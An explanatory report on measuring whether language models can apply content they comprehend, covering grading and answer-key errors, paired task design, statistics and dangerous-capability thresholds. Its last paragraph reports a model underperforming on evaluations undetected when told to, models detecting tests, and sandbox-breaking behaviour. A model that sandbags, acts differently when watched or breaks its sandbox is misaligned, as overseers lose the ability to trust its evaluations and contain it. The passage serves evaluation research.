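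A misgrading rate of 5% may be optimistic. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) compared language models with teaching assistants in marking students' software diagrams. The models were 85% to 89% accurate overall, but accuracy fell as low as 55.1% on the more complicated parts. They were generally too harsh. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models acting as judges can also be too lenient, sometimes accepting long answers that are wrong.

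Errors of this size could account for some of the smaller gaps in earlier studies. In the study of tool use, people agreed with about 90% of the labels for which tools a task needed, so mistaken labels might explain much of a 4% or 7% failure rate. They can't explain Qwen3-235B's 45% failure rate without reasoning. Labelling errors also can't explain why Gemma 2 pressed the right button after only 21% of its correct calculations, since nobody had to judge the quality of an answer to get that result. Gemma 2 is also unlikely to have guessed many of those calculations.

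### Wrong answer keys

Sometimes the official answer is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such errors in seven collections of test questions by comparing the answers of 114 models. They used a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is a model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The floor c allows for guessing, and the ceiling d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model gives the official answer. Land and Bikel fitted this curve to each question twice, with d set to 1 and then to 0. If 0 fitted better, stronger models were less likely to give the official answer, which suggested that it was wrong.

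Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong labels, according to reference judgements that GPT-5.4 compiled from several strong models. Some errors came unchanged from older collections. Other questions had no single best answer. In one, both options correctly gave an angle as 37°, one in a short paragraph and the other in numbered steps, but only the paragraph counted as right. By Land and Bikel's figures, roughly 6% to 7% of the questions they fitted were mislabelled or debatable.

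A wrong label on a use task causes a correct answer to be scored as a failure. On a comprehension question, a model that misread the passage can pass by happening to match the wrong label. Evaluators need to check each suspicious question by hand before deleting it, because strong models that share a real failure to use something will also disagree with a correct label.

Correcting the labels doesn't remove every failure. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen collections to minimise errors and ambiguity. Leading models of the time still made mistakes on simple tasks such as primary-school maths problems.

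### One wording and one attempt

An evaluator who asks each question in only one wording can mistake inconsistency for a gap. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions in their original form and in five paraphrases. On average, models changed their answer at least once on 15% to 30% of the questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting a strict score, an average across wordings, and an "any" score, which credits a model for what it can do under at least one wording.

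Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, because they usually choose words partly at random. Overall scores are still fairly steady. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, ran each test three times and found that almost 90% of results varied by less than one point, although a 100-question test varied more. *GIM* (2026) used 820 questions and found that running the test once instead of five times would not meaningfully change the ranking of models.

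But a model's total score can stay the same while its individual answers change, for example if it gets five questions wrong that it got right before and five right that it got wrong. The conditional failure rate depends on these individual results. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any comprehension question and a 90% chance of passing any use task, with every attempt independent. Its conditional failure rate will be 10%, but it would also fail 10% of the comprehension questions it had passed if it answered them again. An evaluator should therefore repeat the comprehension questions and subtract this second rate from the conditional failure rate, or at least report it. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) asked every question three times and recorded whether the model was right every time, wrong every time or inconsistent.

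### Tests that hide a gap

Memorisation can create a false gap or hide a real one. A model that has memorised only the answer to the comprehension question may pass without understanding the passage and then fail the use task. A model that has also memorised the solution to the use task can pass both, even if it can't use what it has understood. Hu and Frank weren't very worried about memorisation because they compared two forms of the same problem and had no strong reason to think it would help more with one than the other. That reasoning doesn't apply when an evaluator pairs a well-known reading test with newly written use tasks.

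In a typical false-belief story, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, another character moves it, and the reader has to say where the first character thinks it is. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier findings that models do well on the standard stories but poorly after small changes. A use task that keeps the standard story could therefore make a model look more capable than it is. For *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers searched the training data of two open model families to make sure that the test stories weren't in it. They took the stories from an earlier study, partly because its design kept simple cues from giving away the answer.

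Outsiders can't search most companies' training data for test questions, but they can check how often a model agrees with wrong answers in a test's answer key. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data might have included the test questions, or its developers might have tuned it too closely to such tests.

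A use task can also hide a gap by repeating the comprehension question. For example, a model asked to "plan a lorry round that avoids any bridge closed after 6 p.m." doesn't have to work out which fact it needs. Asking the comprehension question first in the same conversation can also hide a gap, because the model can then read its own answer while it plans.

### Checks for a reported gap

Before accepting a gap as real, an evaluator should check that:

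- the model passes the comprehension question repeatedly, in several wordings and without options to guess from
- the model passes the use task when the request states the content outright
- the model can explain the use task's instructions, and its mistakes don't fit a different task
- the gap remains when the use task has a simpler answer format
- people have checked the answer keys and a sample of the grader's decisions, including answers it accepted
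- the conditional failure rate is clearly higher than guessing, misgrading and inconsistent answers would produce
- the passages and tasks are new, and each use task runs in a separate conversation without repeating the comprehension question's wording.

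## How can an evaluation test whether content is usable?

An evaluator who finds a gap after a test is over often can't explain it, because the test didn't include the runs that would distinguish between possible explanations. It is better to plan those runs in advance, starting with what the score is supposed to be evidence of, since this determines which passages, uses and controls the test needs.

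### State the claim

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for personality traits and other things that nobody can observe directly. Kearns (2026) applies it to language models in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. People who want a model to file their taxes need to know whether it can do maths, and its score on any one set of maths problems matters to them only as evidence of that.

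One way to support construct validity is to show that a test's scores correlate more strongly with scores on other tests of the same ability than with scores on tests of different abilities. This is harder with language models, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns argues that size predicts performance so strongly that statistical estimates of separate abilities can measure little except size. Reading and planning scores might therefore rise together across fifty models, even if a reading score did not predict how well a particular model uses what it reads.

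For Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from leading conferences.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it is a valid measure | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined set of tasks | 17.1% |
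| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The definitions were often of disputed or vague concepts: 47.8% covered something that researchers define in different ways or have no clear definition for. This percentage is approximate because reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately.

Bean and colleagues also discuss GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Its creators say that the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in either. Bean and colleagues recommend assessing how much each contributes.

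"The model understands traffic notices" is too vague to test. A better claim is that when a notice appears early in a conversation, the model accounts for it in later delivery plans without a reminder. From this claim, an evaluator can tell that the test needs delivery plans, a gap between the notice and those plans, and a condition with no reminder.

### Write new passages

The passages should describe invented bridges, towns and rules, so that they can't have appeared in the model's training data. Even then, the model may choose the right action without using the passage, for instance by avoiding all bridges in the evening as a precaution. The evaluator can measure how often this happens by running each use task once without the passage.

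Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, tested assistants that store what users say and search it later. They paired each of 125 facts about a user with a direct question about the fact and an indirect request that depends on it. For example, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a recipe for macarons, which contain almond flour. With one basic search method, the fact reached the model in only 1 of the 125 indirect tasks, but 12 answers received credit for taking it into account. At least 11 answers therefore earned credit without the fact, perhaps because the model adds allergy warnings to recipes anyway.

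The use tasks must also depend on the same content as the comprehension question. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang et al., 2026) turned Korean exam questions into harder ones that require the same knowledge. GPT-5.5 listed the facts and rules behind each question, how they relate and what knowledge to leave out, then wrote new questions from the list. Of these drafts, 1.9% required outside knowledge, compared with 20.4% when GPT-5.5 had no list and was only told to rely on the same knowledge.

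For the bridge passage, the list would contain the bridge, the vehicles and the closing hour. A delivery task that depends on the legal definition of a lorry would need knowledge that isn't on the list.

### Pair each question with several uses

A model can succeed at one use of some content and fail at another. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, used short stories with three questions each: one about a character's state of mind, one about what the character will do, and one asking for a judgement of the behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answered 99.4% of the questions about states of mind correctly, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour and 26.2% of those asking for a judgement. Each question had two options, so random guessing would have scored 50%, and the model must have favoured the wrong answers on those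 last two kinds of question.

When the prompt included an example question and answer from a related story, the model's behaviour score rose to 66.0%, but its judgement score fell to 14.0%. An evaluator who tested only behaviour would have concluded that the example helped the model apply what it had recognised.

*We Are What We Remember* (2026) reports similar variation for models that play a character in long conversations. When researchers supplied the correct memory, the model answered 96.67% of direct questions but used the memory properly in only 50.65% of the situations that called for it. Across five kinds of situation, the success rate ranged from 20% to about 64%.

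Existing exams contain few suitable use tasks. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 7,340 questions from three Korean collections, and it classified 61.1% as requiring only recall of a fact or rule. In the bridge example, the evaluator would write a comprehension question for each notice and add several tasks from the earlier list, such as an inference, a delivery plan and a request to withhold the hours.

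### Choose uses from the intended deployment

An evaluator can't list every way to use the fact that a bridge is closed, so they have to choose some to test. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another random sample from the same exam. This reasoning doesn't cover tasks of a different kind.

A haulage company that wants to use the model could start with the requests its dispatchers already handle. The evaluator would sort the requests into groups, such as delivery rounds, bookings and customer enquiries, and draw some at random from each. Choosing questions because they are easy to obtain can distort the results. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score doesn't predict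 performance with larger numbers.

Li, Du and colleagues weighted their ten subject areas by how often each came up in 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. But within each area they chose unusually difficult cases. They discarded 700 of 1,000 candidates because the fact and the later request were too similar. The study's failure rates therefore apply to cases where the connection between fact and request is hard to spot, and ordinary requests probably include many easier ones.

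Distant uses like these still belong in the test, because a model is least likely to apply the content in such cases. For example, a festival organiser might ask when a band should load its equipment, without mentioning bridges or lorries. If distant uses are rare in practice but common in the test, the evaluator should report them separately and weight them by their share of real requests when calculating an overall rate. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of ordinary requests and 40% of distant ones, and distant requests make up 10% of real traffic. The overall rate is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%. An unweighted test with equal numbers of each would give 67.5%.

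Selecting items that models fail helps to find weaknesses, but it also makes failures more common than they would be in a random sample. Kim and colleagues started from questions that at least two of three Korean models had answered wrongly, and they rejected drafts that a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, answered correctly. Li, Du and colleagues chose their items without looking at any system's answers.

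Even a well-chosen sample supports only a limited claim. If a model passes tests involving delivery rounds, bookings and enquiries, the evaluator can say that the model uses closure notices in requests like those. The evaluator would need another test to find out whether it would also use them to advise a driver contesting a fine.

### Vary delay, distraction, wording and reminders

The evaluator can place the notice just before the request or many messages earlier. Li, Du and colleagues followed each fact with 38 further sessions of ordinary conversation. Six memory systems then recalled 76% to 100% of the facts when asked directly, but took account of them in at most 14.4% of the indirect tasks. When the researchers gave the fact directly to the same model, GPT-5-mini, it succeeded in 84.0% of these tasks.

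The model could therefore use most of these facts, and failures usually occurred because the search software didn't retrieve them. For example, a search for "macaron" might not return a note about tree nuts. Keeping a user profile in the model's context at all times raised success to 68.8%. The low score is the relevant one for a claim about the whole assistant, because users receive answers from the model and its memory together. To test a claim about the model alone, the evaluator needs to check that the content reached it.

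Distraction and delay need separate conditions, because if both were added together, either could have caused a drop in performance. To distract the model, the evaluator might add sums, as Emura and Sugawara did, or unrelated traffic news. Rewording both the notice and the request shows whether success depends on a particular phrase.

An evaluation should use both a specific reminder, which mentions the traffic notice, and a generic one, which asks the model to check that its plan takes account of all the relevant information. Comparing their results separates the value of the specific information from the effect of encouraging caution. *After the Fix* (2026), which concerns AI agents that reuse lessons from corrected work, proposes a generic reminder for the same reason.

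The test should also include notices that don't affect the plan, such as one that closes the bridge only to buses. A model that avoids every bridge it has read about will pass the ordinary items, but on these it will send lorries on needless detours.

In Saxena and colleagues' study, reminding Llama of the character's state of mind raised its score on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. They conclude from such improvements that the ordinary test understated what a model could achieve, but they don't assume the model already had all the knowledge it needed. When a model still fails, they conclude only that the help they tried has limits, and they leave open whether other help would work.

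### Supply the content or the inference

A model that fails after a reminder may be unable to find the rule in the earlier text, work out what it implies or plan the round. The evaluator separates these problems by stating the rule in the request in one run and stating what follows from it in the next: "The lorry cannot cross the north bridge at 7 p.m." In the second run, the model still has to find another route and arrange the stops.

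Kim and colleagues tested eight models in this way. The models answered each question without help, then with three relevant facts, and finally with additional statements about how the facts relate. These statements were written without access to the question, which made them less likely to give away the answer.

The answers to some questions depended on whether a case met the condition of a single rule. Given the facts, seven of the eight models answered 83.3% to 100% of these questions correctly. Other questions involved at least two rules that might apply, such as a bridge closure with an exemption for urgent deliveries. On these, accuracy was between 62.7% and 94.3% with the facts alone, and the further statements added 2.9 to 15.3 points. Those gains suggest that models had trouble applying the facts, in addition to recalling them.

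Kim and colleagues compared models' unaided scores on the two types, using 30 exam questions that they had adapted into both. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% on each type, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 93.3% to 81.7% when rules competed. With only 30 original questions, that drop is equivalent to about three and a half questions.

Some content cannot be expressed in a sentence. On the hidden maps that Matsutani and colleagues studied, "move two steps to the right" has no fixed meaning, because the same list of words also fits a rotated or reflected version of the map. In such cases the evaluator can describe the whole map, as Lepori and colleagues did, or provide solved examples.

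It also helps to know how well anyone could do with the same information. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) compares models with a program that receives the same observations and chooses nearly optimal actions. The program has an advantage because it also knows the simulation's exact probabilities, which the models get only as a description in words. In the bridge example, ordinary route-planning software could use the map and closures to check whether a legal round exists, and if none does, the item is faulty.

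### Run the tasks with and without written reasoning

Where a model allows it, the evaluator should run each condition both with and without a chain of thought. The runs without one show whether the model can use the content when it answers immediately. The evaluator should base any claim about usability on the runs that match the intended deployment, because those show what users will get.

Comparing the two sets of runs is more reliable than searching the chain of thought for the moment when the model considered the rule. In the maze that Okcu and colleagues studied, the model stated a clear choice in its chain of thought in 753 decisions. In 99.87% of these, its preferred move had settled before it stated the choice, typically about 520 tokens earlier.

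### Calculate the rates

Suppose an evaluator invents 200 traffic notices, and the model answers the comprehension question correctly for 190 of them. Each notice is paired with one delivery request that depends on it. The model plans each delivery round in separate conversations, once without help, once with a reminder of the notice, and once with the necessary inference stated for it.

| Condition | Correct plans | Share of 190 | 95% interval |
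|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 95 | 50% | 43–57% |
| Reminder | 152 | 80% | 74–85% |
| Inference supplied | 180 | 95% | 91–97% |

The conditional failure rate is therefore 50% without help, 20% with a reminder and 5% with the inference supplied. The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which Li, Du and colleagues also use:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct plans, n is 190, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The intervals account for chance variation in which notices the evaluator wrote, but not for mistakes in grading or a poor choice of uses.

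The simplest interpretation is that the model lost 30 points because it had no reminder (57 notices), 15 because it failed to draw the inference (28 notices) and 5 because it made planning errors (10 notices). This interpretation depends on several assumptions.

One is that help never hurts. The reminder might have corrected 67 plans and spoiled 10 that were right without it, which would also leave a net gain of 57. The evaluator can check by comparing the results notice by notice. With g plans gained and l lost, the standard error of the difference is:

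√(g + l − (g − l)²/n) ÷ n

If the reminder corrected 57 plans and spoiled none, the interval for the 30-point gain runs from about 23 to 37 points. If it corrected 67 and spoiled 10, the interval widens to about 22 to 38 points. Repeating each condition would show how many plans change even when the help stays the same.

Another assumption is that the reminder only brings the notice to mind. If it also changes the model's disposition or prompts it to work out what the notice implies, those effects account for some of the 30 points. If the generic reminder had produced 130 correct plans, 35 of the 57 gains wouldn't have required any mention of the notice.

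The supplied inference must also leave the planning to the model. Supplying "Send the lorry over the south bridge" would reveal part of the plan and make the last loss look smaller than it is.

The calculation attributes each failure only to the last obstacle the evaluator removed. For the 10 notices where the model failed every time, it may also have failed to think of the closure when it had no reminder. The results from all three conditions also need the corrections for guessing and misgrading.

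With five uses per notice instead of one, the evaluator would have 950 results, but they wouldn't be independent, because a confusing notice could spoil all five of its results. A standard correction divides the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of uses per notice and ρ is how strongly results for the same notice correlate. If ρ is 0.5, the 950 results provide about as much information as 317 independent ones.

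The evaluator should report the results for each use and condition separately. In Saxena and colleagues' study, readers couldn't tell from Llama's overall score of 51.5% that its recognition was near-perfect and its predictions were poor. Li, Yue and colleagues use a joint score that combines how well a model lists the tools it needs with how well it chooses tools in practice. Qwen3-Max completed 96.0% of the tasks that needed no tools, but its joint score was only 15.5%, which reflected unnecessary tool use that the completion rate didn't measure. However, the joint score combines two averages, so it can't replace the conditional failure rate.

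### What the procedure costs

A full version of the test requires many runs. With 200 notices and five uges each, six conditions (no notice, no reminder, two kinds of reminder, the rule stated and the inference supplied) require 6,000 runs. Running each with and without written reasoning doubles that to 12,000, and crossing these with two delays and three wordings brings the total to 72,000, before any repeats. An evaluator can avoid most of these runs by testing the main conditions on every notice, and delay, distraction and wording only on a random subset. Greater precision also requires more notices, about four times as many to halve the width of a confidence interval.

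Writing good items may take more work than running the model. Kim and colleagues started with 1,964 drafts, of which 623 passed their automated checks. Annotators examined 301 of these and still found defects in 49. After revisions, 287 questions remained. Li, Du and colleagues kept 113 of their 1,000 machine-written candidates and added 12 by hand.

Often a single test is enough. If the company only wants the model to copy closing times from notices into a database, a comprehension test on a random sample of those notices also tests the job. If it wants delivery plans and only needs to decide whether the model is good enough, it can test unprompted plans on a representative sample of requests and decide from the success rate, without any comprehension questions. The paired tasks and controls are worthwhile when the company wants to know what to fix or hopes to rely on comprehension scores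 for work it hasn't tested.

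## What may be concluded about a model's capabilities from a comprehension or knowledge score?

A company that uses comprehension scores to predict how a model will do on untested work will often be roughly right, because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. The score is much weaker evidence that a particular model can use a particular piece of content. It is also weak evidence about dangerous abilities, which developers have to assess when deciding whether a model needs stricter safeguards.

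### How well one score predicts another

Factor analysis, long used to study human intelligence, looks for a few underlying factors that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) applied it to 29 language models. According to Kearns, the average correlation between two tasks was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The largest factor, which the researchers named "Comprehension", had a correlation of 0.51 with a "Reasoning" factor and 0.70 with the logarithm of the models' size, another sign that size strongly influences scores.

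Newer models show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in their scores. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers 54 benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Across eight models, one dimension explained 73.7% of the variation.

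Predicting one score from another is harder than these percentages suggest. The typical error is √(1 − r²) times what it would be if we guessed the average every time, where r is the correlation between the two scores. With a correlation of 0.56, the error is only 17% smaller. If one factor explains 75% of the variation in each of two benchmarks and nothing else connects them, their correlation is 0.75, and the error is about a third smaller.

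Several scores together can predict more than one. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a system that estimates a model's missing benchmark scores from those already available. It builds on the finding that two dimensions describe the scores best, which we can write as:

transformed score ≈ a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

The two a's describe the model and the two b's describe the benchmark. A few known scores are enough to estimate the a's, and the formula then gives the model's other scores. The scores need transforming because they bunch together near the top of easy benchmarks. Under one transformation, the logit, a rise from 98% to 99% is about equal to a rise from 50% to 67%.

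*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) acknowledges that the results depend heavily on the choice of models and benchmarks. Correlations tend to be stronger when the models range from very weak to very strong. If a company is choosing between three leading models with comprehension scores of 94%, 95% and 96%, those scores reveal little about which one plans best. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* also found a second dimension for the harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools. A model's score in one harness may therefore not carry over to another.

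*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that one dimension explained 95.25% of the variation among ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. However, the researchers seem to have first rescaled each model's scores to the same average, which removes the difference between strong and weak models. If so, the figure shows that the models tended to score low on the same tasks, but not that a model that does well on one task will do well on the others.

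### A perfect correlation with many failures

Suppose five models each read 100 traffic notices and, for each notice, answer a comprehension question and draw up a delivery plan that depends on it. The last two columns show how the models did on the notice about the north bridge.

| Model | Questions right | Plans right | North bridge question | North bridge plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | Right | Wrong |
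| B | 60 | 30 | Wrong | Wrong |
| C | 70 | 40 | Right | Right |
| D | 80 | 50 | Right | Wrong |
| E | 90 | 60 | Right | Wrong |

The correlation between the two scores is exactly 1. If a sixth model answered 75 questions correctly and followed the same pattern, we could predict that it would get 45 plans right.

Model E has the highest scores, yet it correctly stated that the bridge was closed and then sent a lorry over it. The totals alone show that its conditional failure rate is at least 33% (30 ÷ 90) and that model A's is at least 60%.

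The correlation doesn't reveal these failures because it depends only on how the models compare with one another. If every model got another 20 plans wrong, the correlation would still be 1. It also doesn't show which notices a model can use. Only model C, whose scores were in the middle, planned correctly around the north bridge.

The pattern may also fail to hold for a new model. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation in 12 tests, but raised the question of whether it reflected general intelligence or achievement, meaning what the models had learned. If the factor mostly reflects achievement, training a model on many reading questions could raise its comprehension score without improving its planning. Anyone who relied on the old correlation would then overestimate how well the model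 plans.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

An evaluator usually shows that a model has a capability by getting it to do the task. To rule the capability out, the evaluator has to show that the model would fail even if a skilled person tried hard to make it succeed.

Knowledge tests are more useful for ruling out a capability than for confirming one. Carrying out a dangerous procedure requires certain knowledge, so a model that lacks it and can't look it up is unlikely to be much help. But a model that has the knowledge may still be unable to apply it, just as some agents state the right step and then don't take it.

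Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some practical ability. Every model with the ability would pass a knowledge test, but so would 60% of models without it. Failing the test would rule out the ability, while passing would raise the chance that the model has it only to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 16%.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has an ability, and an evaluator sets a practical task that no model can pass without it. With poor prompts and missing tools, even a model with the ability passes only half the time. A pass proves that the model has the ability, but a failure lowers the chance only to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.9), or about 5%. If better prompts and tools give a capable model a 95% chance of passing, a failure lowers the chance from 10% to about 0.6%. Failure on the same task is therefore stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability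 when the prompts and tools are better.

Evaluators also need to elicit a model's best answers on knowledge tests, because the model may refuse questions it could answer correctly. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, had access to versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without the usual filtering of biological content when it evaluated the model in April 2026.

When a model gets a high knowledge score, its developer often can no longer rule out a capability but still hasn't shown that the model has it. In 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because better test results meant the company could no longer "confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. Similarly, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent that year as having High biological capability, although the agent's system card reported no "definitive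 evidence" that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

Both decisions were precautions and don't show that either model could provide this help. A high score on a test of hazardous knowledge would not have shown it either. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, questioned how well such tests reflect the danger of someone developing a weapon.

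### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much language models help people with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-six participants had access to the internet, and the other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. The researchers chose these models for their scores on biology benchmarks, on which leading models were already outperforming experts.

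Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 participants with access to models (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). These counts are too small to rule out an effect of the models. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% would succeed with models and 18.8% without. At the completion rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

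After the trial, they therefore combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that access to models makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect. Other results point towards a modest benefit. For 21 of 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of participants reached the step with models than without. With models, 68.8% of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% without, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

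Hong and colleagues conclude that the trial probably rules out more than a 2.62-fold benefit on a typical task. For the core sequence, the upper end of their estimate was a 2.35-fold benefit, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 15%. Whether that much help would be dangerous depends on how many people might try and how much harm a single success could do.

The trial measured what people achieved with a model, so its results don't give a conditional failure rate for the models. Some failures did begin with the models, which frequently recommended wrong sequences and materials in the task that involved assembling DNA. But novices may also have asked the wrong questions, failed to notice bad answers, or lacked the manual skill to follow good ones. Of those with access to models, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful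 than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory techniques are easier to learn by watching.

Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. All had received four hours of training in using language models, and Hong and colleagues suggest that getting good results may take more expertise than this. Such limited elicitation is realistic for predicting what untrained people would achieve, but it is a poor basis for ruling out what a skilled and determined group could do. The models also date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as an estimate of the worst-case risk from leading models.

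### How developers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold

Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. Many of the tests measure knowledge. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' practices, lists multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects and TroubleshootingBench, an OpenAI test about errors in real laboratory work. Other tests require the model to carry out tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software.

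Knowledge tests are becoming less useful for threshold decisions. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on its tests of biological knowledge. It described the model's results on practical computer-based tasks as strong but "less conclusive". Once models outscore experts, a knowledge test can no longer rule out that they have enough knowledge to be dangerous, and it doesn't show what they can do with that knowledge.

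Anthropic's higher biological threshold, CB-2, concerns whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to create a novel biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, had not reached it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment, notes how much this conclusion depends on tests that people have to run. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

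Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes evidence from the model's system card, mainly an exercise in which experts used the model to write reports on two scenarios. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days. However, no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

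Anthropic describes the model as highly capable of supporting literature reviews and computational analysis, but poor at judging which ideas are new and which technical details matter. This is close to the difference between having knowledge and being able to use it. But the teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes at least partly to the software around the model. Better software might have raised the feasibility scores, so they are weaker evidence of inability than they seem. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have changed it.

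OpenAI's latest system card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), lists its biological tests under three headings: those used to assess High capability, those used to assess Critical capability, and "additional informational assessments". This makes it easier to see which results OpenAI used for a threshold and which it reported as background.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The threshold describes something a model does, so correct answers to questions about how such attacks work couldn't establish that a model had reached it. Tasks are also easier to use as evidence in cybersecurity than in biology, because an evaluator can run an attack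 on a test system and see whether it works.

Even when a threshold is numerical, it can be hard to rule out that a model has crossed it. Anthropic judged that using Mythos 5.2 internally doesn't double the overall pace of its AI research. Mowshowitz disputes this, citing an estimate that progress is 1.88 times as fast, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Because the interval includes 2, the estimate doesn't rule out a doubling.

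Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Astra went undetected when OpenAI told it to underperform in evaluations. This doesn't show that Astra would underperform without being told to, but OpenAI's monitoring might miss it if it did. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model can't produce a working attack by underperforming, so this problem mainly affects attempts to show that a model lacks a capability.
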